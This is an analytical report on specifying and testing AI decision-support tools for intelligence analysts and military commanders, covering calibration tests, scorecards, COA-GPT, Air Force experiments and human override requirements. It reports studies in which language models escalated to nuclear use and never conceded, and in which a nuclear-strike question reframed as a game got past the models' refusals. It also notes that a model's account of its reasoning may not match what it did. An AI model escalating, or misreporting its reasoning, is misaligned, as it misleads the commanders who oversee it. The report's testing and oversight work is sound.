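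Suppose the invented site-scanning tool can also draft text. When the imagery analyst passes on a flag, the tool uses the images and other reporting to draft a paragraph about the site for the all-source analyst. The limits in the tests below are also invented.

### From the standards to testable requirements

**Sourcing.** Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. A link under each sentence identifies the source, but the reader also needs to know how old an image is, whether an agent saw what they reported or only heard about it, and whether the enemy may have staged the scene. A tool can copy such details from the original records, but the analyst must still grade the source's credibility. Language models sometimes cite a real document for something it doesn't contain, so testers have to open the links and check that the documents support the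 text.

- Requirement: every factual sentence in a draft shall link to the passage or image that supports it, and shall show the source's date, its access to the information and any warning in the original report.
- Test: two analysts open the links for 200 sentences about material that the vendor has never seen. The linked source must support at least 190 of the sentences. If the original reports contain 50 warnings, at least 49 must appear in the drafts.

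**Uncertainty.** A product must state how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement, and explain the causes of doubt. A simple program can check whether a draft uses the approved terms, but testing whether the terms are right takes longer.

- Requirement: each major judgement shall carry one of the directive's likelihood terms and the percentage behind it, and the percentages shall match how often such judgements prove correct.
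- Test: the tool answers 300 questions whose outcomes became known only after its training data ends. Of the events it calls "likely", between 55 and 80 per cent must happen, with the matching limits for the other terms. Its Brier score must be below 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The test includes this second measure because, without it, a tool could call every event a "roughly even chance" and pass whenever about half of them happened. That tool would get a Brier score of 0.25, which fails.

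**Fact and inference.** Products must distinguish reported information from assumptions and judgements. "A long vehicle stood at the yard on Tuesday" is reported information. "It has not moved since" is an assumption, and "the enemy is preparing to cross" is a judgement. The worst mistake is to present a judgement as a report, so the requirements should set a separate limit for this error.

- Requirement: the tool shall mark each sentence in a draft as reported, assumed or judged.
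- Test: two analysts label 300 sentences separately, and the testers use those on which they agree. The tool must match at least 95 per cent of the labels, and must mark no more than 1 per cent of the judgements as reported.

**Alternatives.** Analysts must weigh other plausible explanations and, where they can, name indicators that would make each one more or less likely. Testing this on cases in which the first explanation turned out to be wrong is better than counting the alternatives, because a language model can produce a dozen in seconds.

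- Requirement: for each major judgement, the tool shall offer up to three other explanations, each with an indicator that an analyst could look for. It shall show them only after the analyst has entered her own.
- Test: the tool receives the evidence available at the time in 40 past cases that are absent from its training data. The correct explanation must be among its three in at least 30 cases.

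The limit of three keeps the tool from passing by listing everything.

**Change.** Analysts must explain, without boilerplate, how a product's major judgements differ from or agree with earlier ones. In routine reports, they need to mention only changes. Software can help a great deal with this because few analysts remember the exact wording of a report from months ago.

- Requirement: when a draft changes the last published judgement on the subject, the tool shall show both versions and the new information or reasoning behind the change.
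- Test: analysts prepare 50 pairs of judgements, half of which differ in meaning and half only in wording. The tool must flag at least 24 of the 25 real changes and no more than three of the rewordings. For each change it flags, an analyst checks the reason it gives against the sources.

### Standards that resist measurement

The other four standards yield only partial tests.

| Standard | What a tool can do | What a test can count | What people still have to judge |
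|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relevance | Keep the customer's question and deadline next to the draft | Drafts that answer the question on time | Whether the answer is of any use to the customer |
| Clear and logical argument | Put the main message first and point out contradictions | Planted contradictions that it finds | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Accuracy | Word a judgement so that later events can confirm or refute it | Correct, incorrect and unanswered questions | Whether a wrong judgement was reasonable at the time |
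| Visual information | Propose a map or timeline with its sources attached | Readers who can say correctly what it shows | Whether the product needed it |

For the site-scanning tool, accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, because somebody can go back and count the launchers. It is much harder to measure for a judgement such as "the enemy intends to cross the river". If the commander moves the reserve and the enemy stays put, the judgement may have been wrong, or moving the reserve may have deterred the enemy. It may also take years to learn what the enemy intended. A tool can also look accurate because it leaves hard questions unanswered. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, so a test should count unanswered questions as well as wrong answers.

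### Probability, confidence and a model's score

Analysts, commanders and software developers all use numbers and words for uncertainty, but they often mean different things. ICD 203 gives seven bands of likelihood, each with two equivalent terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
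| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Adjacent probability bands share endpoints, so developers need a rule for which term applies at exactly 20 per cent. A product that mixes terms from the two columns must include a disclaimer.

These terms describe the probability of an event. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the subject. An analyst with excellent sources can be highly confident that an event has about an even chance of happening. A model's score is a number the software calculates from its input, and it may not correspond to any probability.

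Suppose the site-scanning tool gives a rail yard a score of 0.9. A staff officer reads this as 90 per cent and writes that new equipment is "very likely". But imagery analysts have checked 50 sites that scored about 0.9 in earlier weeks, and only 20 of them had new equipment. The probability for a site like this is 40 per cent, so the correct term is "unlikely". The score may still rank the sites well. New equipment is so rare that if even a small share of the 9,900 unchanged sites look as if they have it, those sites outnumber the real cases.

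Then an agent reports launchers at the yard. The all-source analyst now thinks they are probably there, so she writes that launchers are likely to be at the yard. She adds in a separate sentence that her confidence is low, because the agent heard about the launchers second-hand and the image is four days old. The directive forbids her to combine a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence, since "low confidence that launchers are likely" could leave a commander unsure whether to worry. A tool should therefore store the score, the probability and the confidence in separate fields. It should show the score as a percentage only if somebody has checked it against outcomes.

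### A scorecard built from the standards

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies the standards directly to AI systems. A team developed it in 2019 as part of a US government programme that pairs officials with private-sector specialists. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) explains that a rater scores the system 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent) on each of the nine standards. A text-summarising system might earn a "good" for separating its results from the underlying data if it stated how many reports each summary used, linked to them and came with documents describing its data and model.

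They demonstrated the scorecard on three systems:

- ACT matches chat messages about a site to moving objects in video. It received 3 for sourcing and accuracy but 0 for alternatives. Blasch and colleagues considered this acceptable, because real-time reporting leaves little time to provide options.
- MIDAT looks for patterns of activity in chat and written reports. It received mostly "fair" ratings and did poorly on alternatives. This time they warned that the gap might prevent its use, depending on the user and the setting.
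- WATCHMAN searches years of documents and other material from more than 30 sources. It received 3 on seven standards and 2 on uncertainty and accuracy.

Blasch and colleagues call these examples notional. They drew on earlier reports of user testing, and Blasch was lead author of a paper they cite on WATCHMAN. WATCHMAN earned full marks for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", but these could be twenty versions of the same idea. ACT earned full marks for accuracy because users could check its results by eye, but that doesn't show the results were right. Two careful raters could easily have disagreed on both ratings.

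The scorecard seems more useful for starting a discussion about a tool than for deciding whether to accept it. The low rating for MIDAT gave its developers and users a specific gap to discuss, and the ACT example shows that a zero rating can reflect the right design choice. But Blasch and colleagues go further, suggesting that a new user who saw certified high ratings could reasonably trust the tool to meet their needs.

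### Whether higher-rated tools earn trust or improve the work

Several members of the scorecard's team later helped test that idea. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two tools, each with one version designed to rate high on the scorecard and another designed to rate low. Professionals each used one version and then rated it from 1 to 4 on each standard, so their totals range from 9 to 36 and aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

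The first tool, Facewise, helped airport security officers decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Both versions gave an answer. The high version also gave a confidence percentage, a check on whether the identity document had expired, and a page of details about the system. The second tool, READIT, grouped and summarised news articles for intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security. The analysts had about an hour to search the articles, some of which pointed to false leads, for a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. The high version let them open the original articles and see how topics were related. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) describes how the designers used the scorecard to choose features, by matching design options to the information users need to decide how far to trust a system.

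| | Facewise, high version | Facewise, low version | READIT, high version | READIT, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Average scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Average performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The scorecard totals differed clearly between versions, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant. Analysts with the better-rated version of READIT wrote slightly worse reports on average, though with so few analysts this could easily be chance. Even so, the results do not suggest that the extra features helped.

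The results on trust were mixed. Officers who used the high version of Facewise trusted it more on one standard questionnaire but not significantly more on another. For READIT, neither questionnaire showed a significant overall difference, though analysts rated the high version better on the part about whether the system was suited to helping them. Across both versions, people who gave a tool high scorecard ratings also tended to report more trust in it. But they answered all the questions in one sitting, so a good general impression of the tool could have raised both sets of answers.

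The most worrying detail for a buyer is the poor face-matching. Both versions used the same kind of weak algorithm, which was right about 95 per cent of the time on ordinary test images but only about 56 per cent on a set of difficult ones, and the researchers deliberately used many difficult pairs. Officers trusted one version more on one measure, even though it was no better at recognising faces. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether people's trust matched the system's performance, and that the link between the scorecard and appropriate trust is still an open question.

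The features show how a design can meet a standard in form only. Facewise offered "alternatives" by displaying the probability that the faces matched and the probability that they didn't, both derived from its confidence score. For uncertainty, READIT displayed model scores of the kind described above, which measured how well a word fitted a topic and how similar two topics were. Analysts rated the two versions about equally on uncertainty. The designers also added filters by place and topic to improve customer relevance, but the two versions' average ratings for relevance were 3.18 and 3.17. In a pilot test, people thought the size of a bubble in a chart showed importance, when it showed frequency.

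READIT relied on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is far weaker than the models in current tools. A newer model might have summarised the articles much better, but its mistakes might also have been more convincing. To find out how a current model handles sources, uncertainty and alternatives, a buyer should run tests like the ones above on the complete tool.

### Unreliable human ratings

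It may seem unfair to hold software to standards when people can't reliably rate human work against them. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), Tim van Gelder, who studies methods of reasoning, questions the official scale for rating products against ICD 203. He points out that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public, which would make it hard for an outside vendor to design for it. He also asks whether the method is efficient and how it treats expertise.

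In the READIT experiment, two researchers separately scored the analysts' reports on a five-point scale, with the correct answer in front of them. Their agreement was 73.91 per cent, which corresponds to 17 of the 23 reports. Scoring the logic of a real assessment, when nobody yet knows the answer, is probably harder. If reviewers often differ by a point, a one-point advantage for a machine's draft over a person's is weak evidence that the machine's draft is better.

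The objection is a good reason to distrust a single reviewer's rating, but not to exempt the tool from these requirements. Most of the tests above rely on counts, such as the number of links that support a sentence or events that happened, and need few opinions. Where opinions are unavoidable, several reviewers can score drafts without knowing whether a person or a tool wrote them, and the results should show how often the reviewers disagreed. Because analysts can also disagree about what is fact and what is inference, that test uses only sentences they labeled the same way. If they agree on just 200 of the 300, the testers need to define the categories more clearly before attributing the problem to the tool.

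### The CIA's machine-written report and its planned coworkers

The CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that will help write key judgements and check drafts. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes deputy director Michael Ellis as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He called AI a future "autonomous mission partner" and said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

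Citing Politico, The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports Ellis's assurance that humans will keep making the important decisions. The agency has disclosed little about the first AI-generated report. Defense One's account doesn't give the report's subject or mention any review of it. Judging a government's intentions would be a much larger achievement than summarising public statements. Outsiders can't treat the report as evidence that AI is ready for such work, because they don't know which kind of report it was or how well it met the nine standards.

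CIA director John Ratcliffe has defended adopting AI quickly, saying that the agency can't wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). No tool can be adopted without risk, but an agency can correct its course only if it notices when something has gone wrong, and for that it needs measurements from the start.

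The coworker that checks drafts is easier to specify than the one that helps write key judgements, because testers can plant the faults:

- Requirement: the tool shall point out each breach of the standards in a draft and name the standard concerned.
- Test: experienced reviewers plant 50 faults of form, such as a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, and 50 faults of substance, such as a hidden assumption that the whole argument depends on. The tool must find at least 48 of the first group and 35 of the second. It may raise no more than 25 false alarms in 50 sound drafts.

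If the test gives only a total score, a tool could score well by catching every error of form but few of substance, and analysts might then mistake a tidy draft for a sound one. The test should also include drafts written by the model that powers the coworker, since a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### What an analyst may delegate

Ellis's assurance depends on where thinking begins, and Pfaff (2026) places that point early. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, she writes that AI cannot think and that the heart of an analyst's work is sensemaking, which includes forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. On that view, a tool that drafts a key judgement has already done some of the thinking, even if an analyst edits every word.

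She notes that a language model, if asked whether it can reason, will answer that it cannot generate new knowledge. This is weak evidence either way, because the answer depends on the model's training and on the wording of the question. Her description of analysts' work is more persuasive, and it creates a difficulty for the requirements in this section. A tool that proposes other explanations is helping to form hypotheses, which is part of what she considers central to an analyst's job.

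Others in the same journal worry more about delegating too little. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it unless they change how they work. Two years earlier, SCSP criticised managers who banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. It expected later systems to transform analysis, and thought it a mistake to treat them as "just another software tool". The gains may be uneven. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* says that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than work with satellite images, intercepts and open sources, where data is plentiful and results are easier to measure.

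Martin's description of intelligence as delegation helps resolve the dispute. A commander delegates making sense of the enemy to an analyst, and the analyst still has to answer for the result when she hands part of that work to a tool. Her ability to check the tool's work matters more than whether the tool truly thinks. She can check three proposed explanations in a few minutes by looking for the indicator that comes with each. To check how a tool weighed an agent's word against a four-day-old image, she has to weigh them again herself, so delegating that step saves time only if she skips the check.

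In the Facewise experiment, officers gave their own answer before they saw the tool's, because the researchers had found earlier that this improved accuracy. The requirement for alternatives follows the same order, so the analyst records her own before she sees the tool's. This doesn't fully address Pfaff's concern, because the analyst may still abandon a good idea when the tool offers a more polished one, but the record will at least show that she had it.

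### Whether the finished report should remain the product

Some writers would replace the report itself, not just change who writes it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that a finished document loses the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the hypotheses she considered and the biases she weighed in her sources. Analysts used to lack the time to record these, but AI tools could make it practical, so the product could become a searchable log of the analysis. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a continuous exchange between people and AI in which collection, analysis and delivery to customers happen at the same time.

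A log would meet some of the nine standards better than a report. It would preserve alternatives and assumptions that a two-page paper has to leave out, and help the next analyst explain why a judgement changed. It would do worse on clear argument, because the directive calls for the main message up front. A commander with 24 hours to move the reserve can't search a log to find out what the intelligence staff thinks. Continuous updating also makes change harder to explain, since a reader can compare today's judgement with last week's only if last week's has been kept unchanged. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, also argues for modernising tradecraft, but its aim is "decision-ready insight", which still requires somebody to decide what the data means.

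Keeping the report and attaching the log to it therefore seems better than choosing one or the other. The tool would save a fixed copy of each published judgement, along with the explanations the analyst rejected and why. It should record what people and software did at each step, because a model's account of how it reached a result may not match what it did. Analysts may write down fewer doubts if every customer can search the log, so an agency should decide who can read it before analysts start writing in it.

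## Writing requirements for commanders' tools

A commander can't publish a low-confidence judgement and return to it next week. In the river example, a commander who is still undecided 24 hours after the launchers arrive has in effect chosen to leave the reserve where it is.

Commanders also need several options, and somebody must have the authority to order each one. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team for battle management, points out in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the option for a general. A tool should therefore show who has to approve each part of an option.

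The law gives commanders duties that analysts don't have. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and must call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military. Commanders also often have poor communications, because the enemy jams them or the headquarters is moving. A tool that depends on a distant data centre may then stop working when the staff most needs it.

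The requirements below are for a second invented tool, which drafts courses of action for the commander. It uses the site-scanning tool's flags, the intelligence staff's reports and the positions of friendly units. The limits in its tests are also invented.

### Scope, data and people

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in April 2025, offers a framework for judging such tools. It suggests that commanders ask whether a tool's scope is clear, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and what the person and the machine can do together.

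**Scope.** *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given point. This job is narrow enough for testers to check the tool thoroughly. At the other extreme is an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Its users are likely to try tasks that nobody has tested.

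A tool can also fail at the task it was built for when it is used in a new place. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Predictions need particular care. An enemy's movements don't follow physical laws the way a missile's path does, so more data can't remove the uncertainty about them, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one.

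**Data.** Commanders often have poor data on the enemy and even on their own forces. Sensors cover some places better than others, and the enemy tries to deceive them. Data about war itself is scarce, and CSET notes that traditional intelligence, which captures more context, can therefore be more valuable than a model's prediction.

Language models can present false information confidently and make up reasons for it. Users may accept a recommendation because it fits what they already believe. An organisation may assign too few people or too little time to a decision because the tool seems capable.

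CSET recommends five precautions: setting criteria for when and where units may use a tool, training and qualifying its operators, certifying units regularly, appointing an officer for responsible AI, and recording incidents. The military unit is mainly responsible for all five, so a contract that covers only the software would leave them out.

The framework is good at raising doubts, but it has no pass mark. "Well defined" becomes testable only when somebody writes the definition down:

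- Requirement: the planning tool shall propose movements, reconnaissance and obstacles for ground units in the regions and seasons for which it has passed a test. If a request falls outside that scope, it shall say so and give no recommendation.
- Test: staff officers write 200 requests, half of them outside the scope, such as choosing a target for an air strike or planning in deep snow. The tool must decline at least 98 of those 100 and no more than five of the others.

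By the same logic, when a commander asks "Will the enemy cross?", the tool can show what each option would lead to if the enemy crosses and if it doesn't, but it shouldn't predict which will happen.

### How a language model writes a course of action

An early and well-documented example is COA-GPT, which two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, did not train a new model. They put everything it needed into the prompt:

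1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a commander, list the orders it may give, and include short extracts from military doctrine on attack and defence.
2. The staff adds the mission, the terrain and the position of every known unit, as text or as text with a map.
3. The model writes a plan in a fixed format, with a name, a summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit.
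4. Software draws the plan on a map. The commander comments in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Once the commander approves, a simulator plays out the plan and counts the losses.

Only the last step checks the plan against anything outside the model. The instructions require the model to explain why each option is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, but a model can write a convincing explanation for an option that has none of these qualities.

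The researchers tested the tool in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A friendly force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below a human expert's, but it beat the earlier AI methods, which had needed long training.

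A commander would want to know how many friendly units a plan is likely to lose, but the score doesn't show this separately. It gives ten points for each unit that crosses a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts ten for each friendly unit lost, so a plan can make up for a lost tank company by getting another one across. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because their tool gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert could change orders throughout the battle.

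Other features of the test made it easier than real planning. The enemy ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and stayed there. The human feedback was the same two instructions each time, and both were sound tactical advice, so the improvement that followed was partly due to the advice. The prompt asked for one plan at a time, so the experiment did not test whether the tool could offer a commander a real choice between plans.

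A tool can easily appear to offer that choice without doing so. "Send the reserve by the north road at hour 20" and "send it by the south road at hour 21" are two options on a screen but nearly the same decision. Destroying the bridge approaches is a different decision, and so is sending a drone for another look before hour 24.

- Requirement: the tool shall offer three to five options that differ in their main action, and every option shall be possible with the time, fuel and units available.
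- Test: the tool plans for 30 situations. Two experienced planners, working separately, group together any options that amount to the same plan and strike out any that could not work. In at least 27 situations, both must be left with three or more different plans.

An option also rests on assumptions and has second-order effects, or consequences of its consequences. Sending the reserve to the river assumes that the road can carry heavy vehicles, and it may leave a town further south undefended. Faster tools can also have second-order effects. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn that artillery units that find targets faster will also run out of ammunition faster, unless resupply speeds up too.

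- Requirement: each option shall list up to five assumptions that would change the choice if they were false, and up to five effects on other units, civilians or later operations.
- Test: testers build one critical assumption and one harmful side effect into each of 40 situations. The tool must list at least 36 of the assumptions and 30 of the side effects.

### The Air Force's experiments

More recent evidence comes from three experiments the US Air Force held in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams from industry and the Air Force had about two weeks to build or adapt tools, and military staff worked through simulated battles in Las Vegas.

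| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Match weapons to targets | Generate whole courses of action |
| Military staff | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Comparison | Staff without the tools, then with them | Staff alone and staff with tools | Staff's options and tools' options |
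| Speed | Seven times faster with the tools | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid solutions | Up to 30 times as many | Several, in less time than the staff |
| Soundness | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | 97% sound for the best tool, 48% for the staff |

The figures come from Air Force officials and press releases. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the staff in DASH 1 used the tools on their second run, in a similar scenario. Some of the gain could therefore have come from practice.

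DASH 2 shows how much a speed figure depends on the method of calculation. Major General Robert Claude said that the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds while the staff produced three in 16 minutes. That makes the tools 120 times faster at finishing a set of options and 400 times faster per option, the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Ohlund's figure, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, was only 16 times. A buyer setting a speed requirement has to specify when timing starts and stops, and whether it includes checking.

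Checking an AI tool's solutions may take far longer than generating them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem. About 30 per cent of one company's recommendations were invalid, though the Air Force said that one correction would have reduced this to below 10 per cent.

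The errors were also hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude's example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He thought people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

The tools' results look much better in DASH 3, but the comparison favoured them. The 97 per cent is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the staff as a whole. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems across air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

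The best tool's developers had also cleaned all the data beforehand, including the spreadsheets. A working headquarters is unlikely to have such clean data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data these tools need is in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself, and they consider access to that data a bigger obstacle than the software.

Weather caused the error in DASH 2, and the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it either. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now handle cloud.

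The Air Force, which ran the experiment and is developing the wider system, also judged which options were sound. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which came from a machine. A buyer could easily address both problems by putting all the options into the same format and having officers from another service score them. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing, so the commanders who will use the tool should also see the results.

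The tools could still help by suggesting options that an officer has never learned to consider, which may matter more than saving seconds. One participant in DASH 2 said that he automatically thought of aircraft when he needed to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. But Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

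The 2026 experiments have moved closer to real work. In May, the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third generated courses of action. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. In a later experiment, the rules of engagement changed while the staff worked, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is valuable because an option that was lawful when the tool wrote it may not be lawful an hour later. The article gives no figures for how well the tools handled the changes.

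### Whether language models lean towards escalation

A set of options can be sound and varied and still push a commander towards force. Researchers have tested language models for this tendency by having them play countries in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early experiment in which five models each played eight imaginary countries in 14-day simulations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their choices followed no predictable pattern.

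Results for newer models are more mixed. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models faced each other in simulated nuclear crises and chose from a scale of actions that went up to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). All of them threatened to use nuclear weapons, but they differed greatly in whether they used them. They were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons but seldom reached all-out war, and they never made even a symbolic concession when losing.

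The rules of a game can produce some of the escalation. In that study, GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one case and 950 in another, but a rule that simulates accidents raised both to 1,000. Its choices were still extreme, but counting only final outcomes would have wrongly attributed two wars to them.

The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game about a resource called "oranium". In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and using them eliminates the opponent and ends the game. A model that launches may be following the game's incentives, so its choice may not match what it would recommend to a real staff.

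These studies are a reason to test for escalation, but they don't show what a particular planning tool will do. The models in the studies made the decisions, whereas a planning tool drafts options for a commander, who may reject them all. Nuclear crises also differ greatly from tactical problems such as a river crossing. The most relevant finding may be the lack of concessions, because a tool that never proposes pulling back would leave out an option that commanders sometimes need.

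- Requirement: every set of options shall include at least one workable option that involves no new use of force, and no option shall exceed the rules of engagement in force at the time. The wording of a request shall not change how forceful the first option is.
- Test: the tool plans for 40 crises, each worded in five ways and in every language the staff uses. Every set must meet the first two conditions. The force of the first option may vary with the wording in no more than two crises.

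Planners should also check that the tool doesn't simply put waiting first every time, which would pass this test and lose the river.

### Whether speed gives commanders time

Supporters of faster planning argue that it gives people more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds while people still make the final decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of planning daily air missions, which takes 72 hours. A shorter cycle would let commanders respond to events from the same day.

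The river example shows how this can help. If the staff needs six hours to prepare options by hand, it has to start by hour 18, using what it knows then. With a tool that takes a minute, it could start at hour 22, after another drone flight, and still have nearly two hours to examine the options. In the meantime, officers could question the assumptions instead of copying figures between spreadsheets. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) also credits such tools with reducing the mental burden on commanders and staffs.

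Critics doubt that anyone will use the saved time this way. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that these tools increase the pace and number of decisions and produce recommendations that are hard to verify under time pressure. The tools also shape the choice before a person sees it, yet the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, adds that algorithms can't decide what deserves priority, and that the promised speed may leave too little time for judgement.

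The experiments so far give the critics some support. The captain whose team completed five or six tasks instead of one had spent the saved time on more tasks. The staff in DASH 1 likewise dealt with twice as many problems. That may be exactly what a force under attack needs, but it isn't extra time to think about each decision. A buyer who wants thinking time has to ask for it and measure it:

- Requirement: with the tool, the staff shall spend at least as long examining the chosen option as it does without the tool, and shall find at least as many of its flaws.
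- Test: comparable staffs plan for 20 situations with the tool and 20 without it, under the same deadlines. Each set of options contains a planted flaw, such as a bridge too weak for tanks. Observers time the review and count the flaws that the staff finds before approval.

This requirement applies to the tool and the staff together, so the vendor can't meet it alone. If the staff fails the test, the remedy may be fewer options or a rule about who has to open the evidence.

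### Rejecting, stopping and recording

Commanders gain little from having time to review an option if they can't change it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the functions of these systems include automating steps that carry out a decision, such as sending orders in the correct format. Once a tool has sent an order, rejecting the next option won't recall that order.

- Requirement: an authorised officer shall be able to reject an option, change any order in it, or stop the tool. After a stop, the tool shall send nothing more and shall list the orders that it has already sent.
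- Test: in an exercise, officers change 50 options and stop the tool 50 times, including while it is sending orders. Every change must survive later revisions by the tool. No order may leave more than five seconds after a stop, and the list must match the network's own log all 50 times.

The record of a decision has to show what the commander knew at the time, because later information can make the choice look better or worse than it was. For example, if a commander holds back the reserve because the map shows no bridging equipment near the river, an investigator needs to know whether the site-scanning tool had checked the sites there or had marked them as covered by cloud.

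- Requirement: for each decision, the tool shall keep the options it offered, the information on the screen and its age, the version of the model, any changes, and the name and authority of the person who decided. Nobody shall be able to alter the record afterwards.
- Test: a reviewer who was absent from the exercise uses the records of 30 decisions to reconstruct who decided, what they could see and which options they rejected. The answers must match a video of the exercise in at least 29 cases. Testers also try to change ten records, and every attempt must fail.

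### When data or links fail

A lost connection is dangerous when the screen looks normal. If the feed from the site-scanning tool stops, yesterday's map may stay on the screen with nothing to show its age. Orders can also become outdated. Suppose the commander approves sending the reserve at hour 20, but the link fails before the order leaves. If the tool automatically sends the order when the link returns at hour 30, the reserve will reach the river at hour 42, six hours after the enemy could have crossed.

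- Requirement: when a feed stops or its data passes an age limit set by the staff, the tool shall mark the affected parts of the map and withdraw any option that depends on them. The last approved plan shall remain readable without a connection. After a link returns, no delayed order shall leave until an officer approves it again.
- Test: testers interrupt the tool 40 times. In some cases they cut the link, and in others they slow it down or keep sending the same old data with a new time stamp. The tool must mark the problem within a minute in at least 38 cases, and must never send a delayed order without new approval.

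Old data with a new time stamp is the hardest of these cases because the connection appears to work. Handing the work back to people after a failure creates its own problems, but they can't take over until the tool alerts them that something is wrong.

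## Guarding against automation bias

An officer can change or stop a tool's orders only if she notices a problem, and people tend to check a tool less when it is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, and an error of omission by failing to act because the tool raised no alarm.

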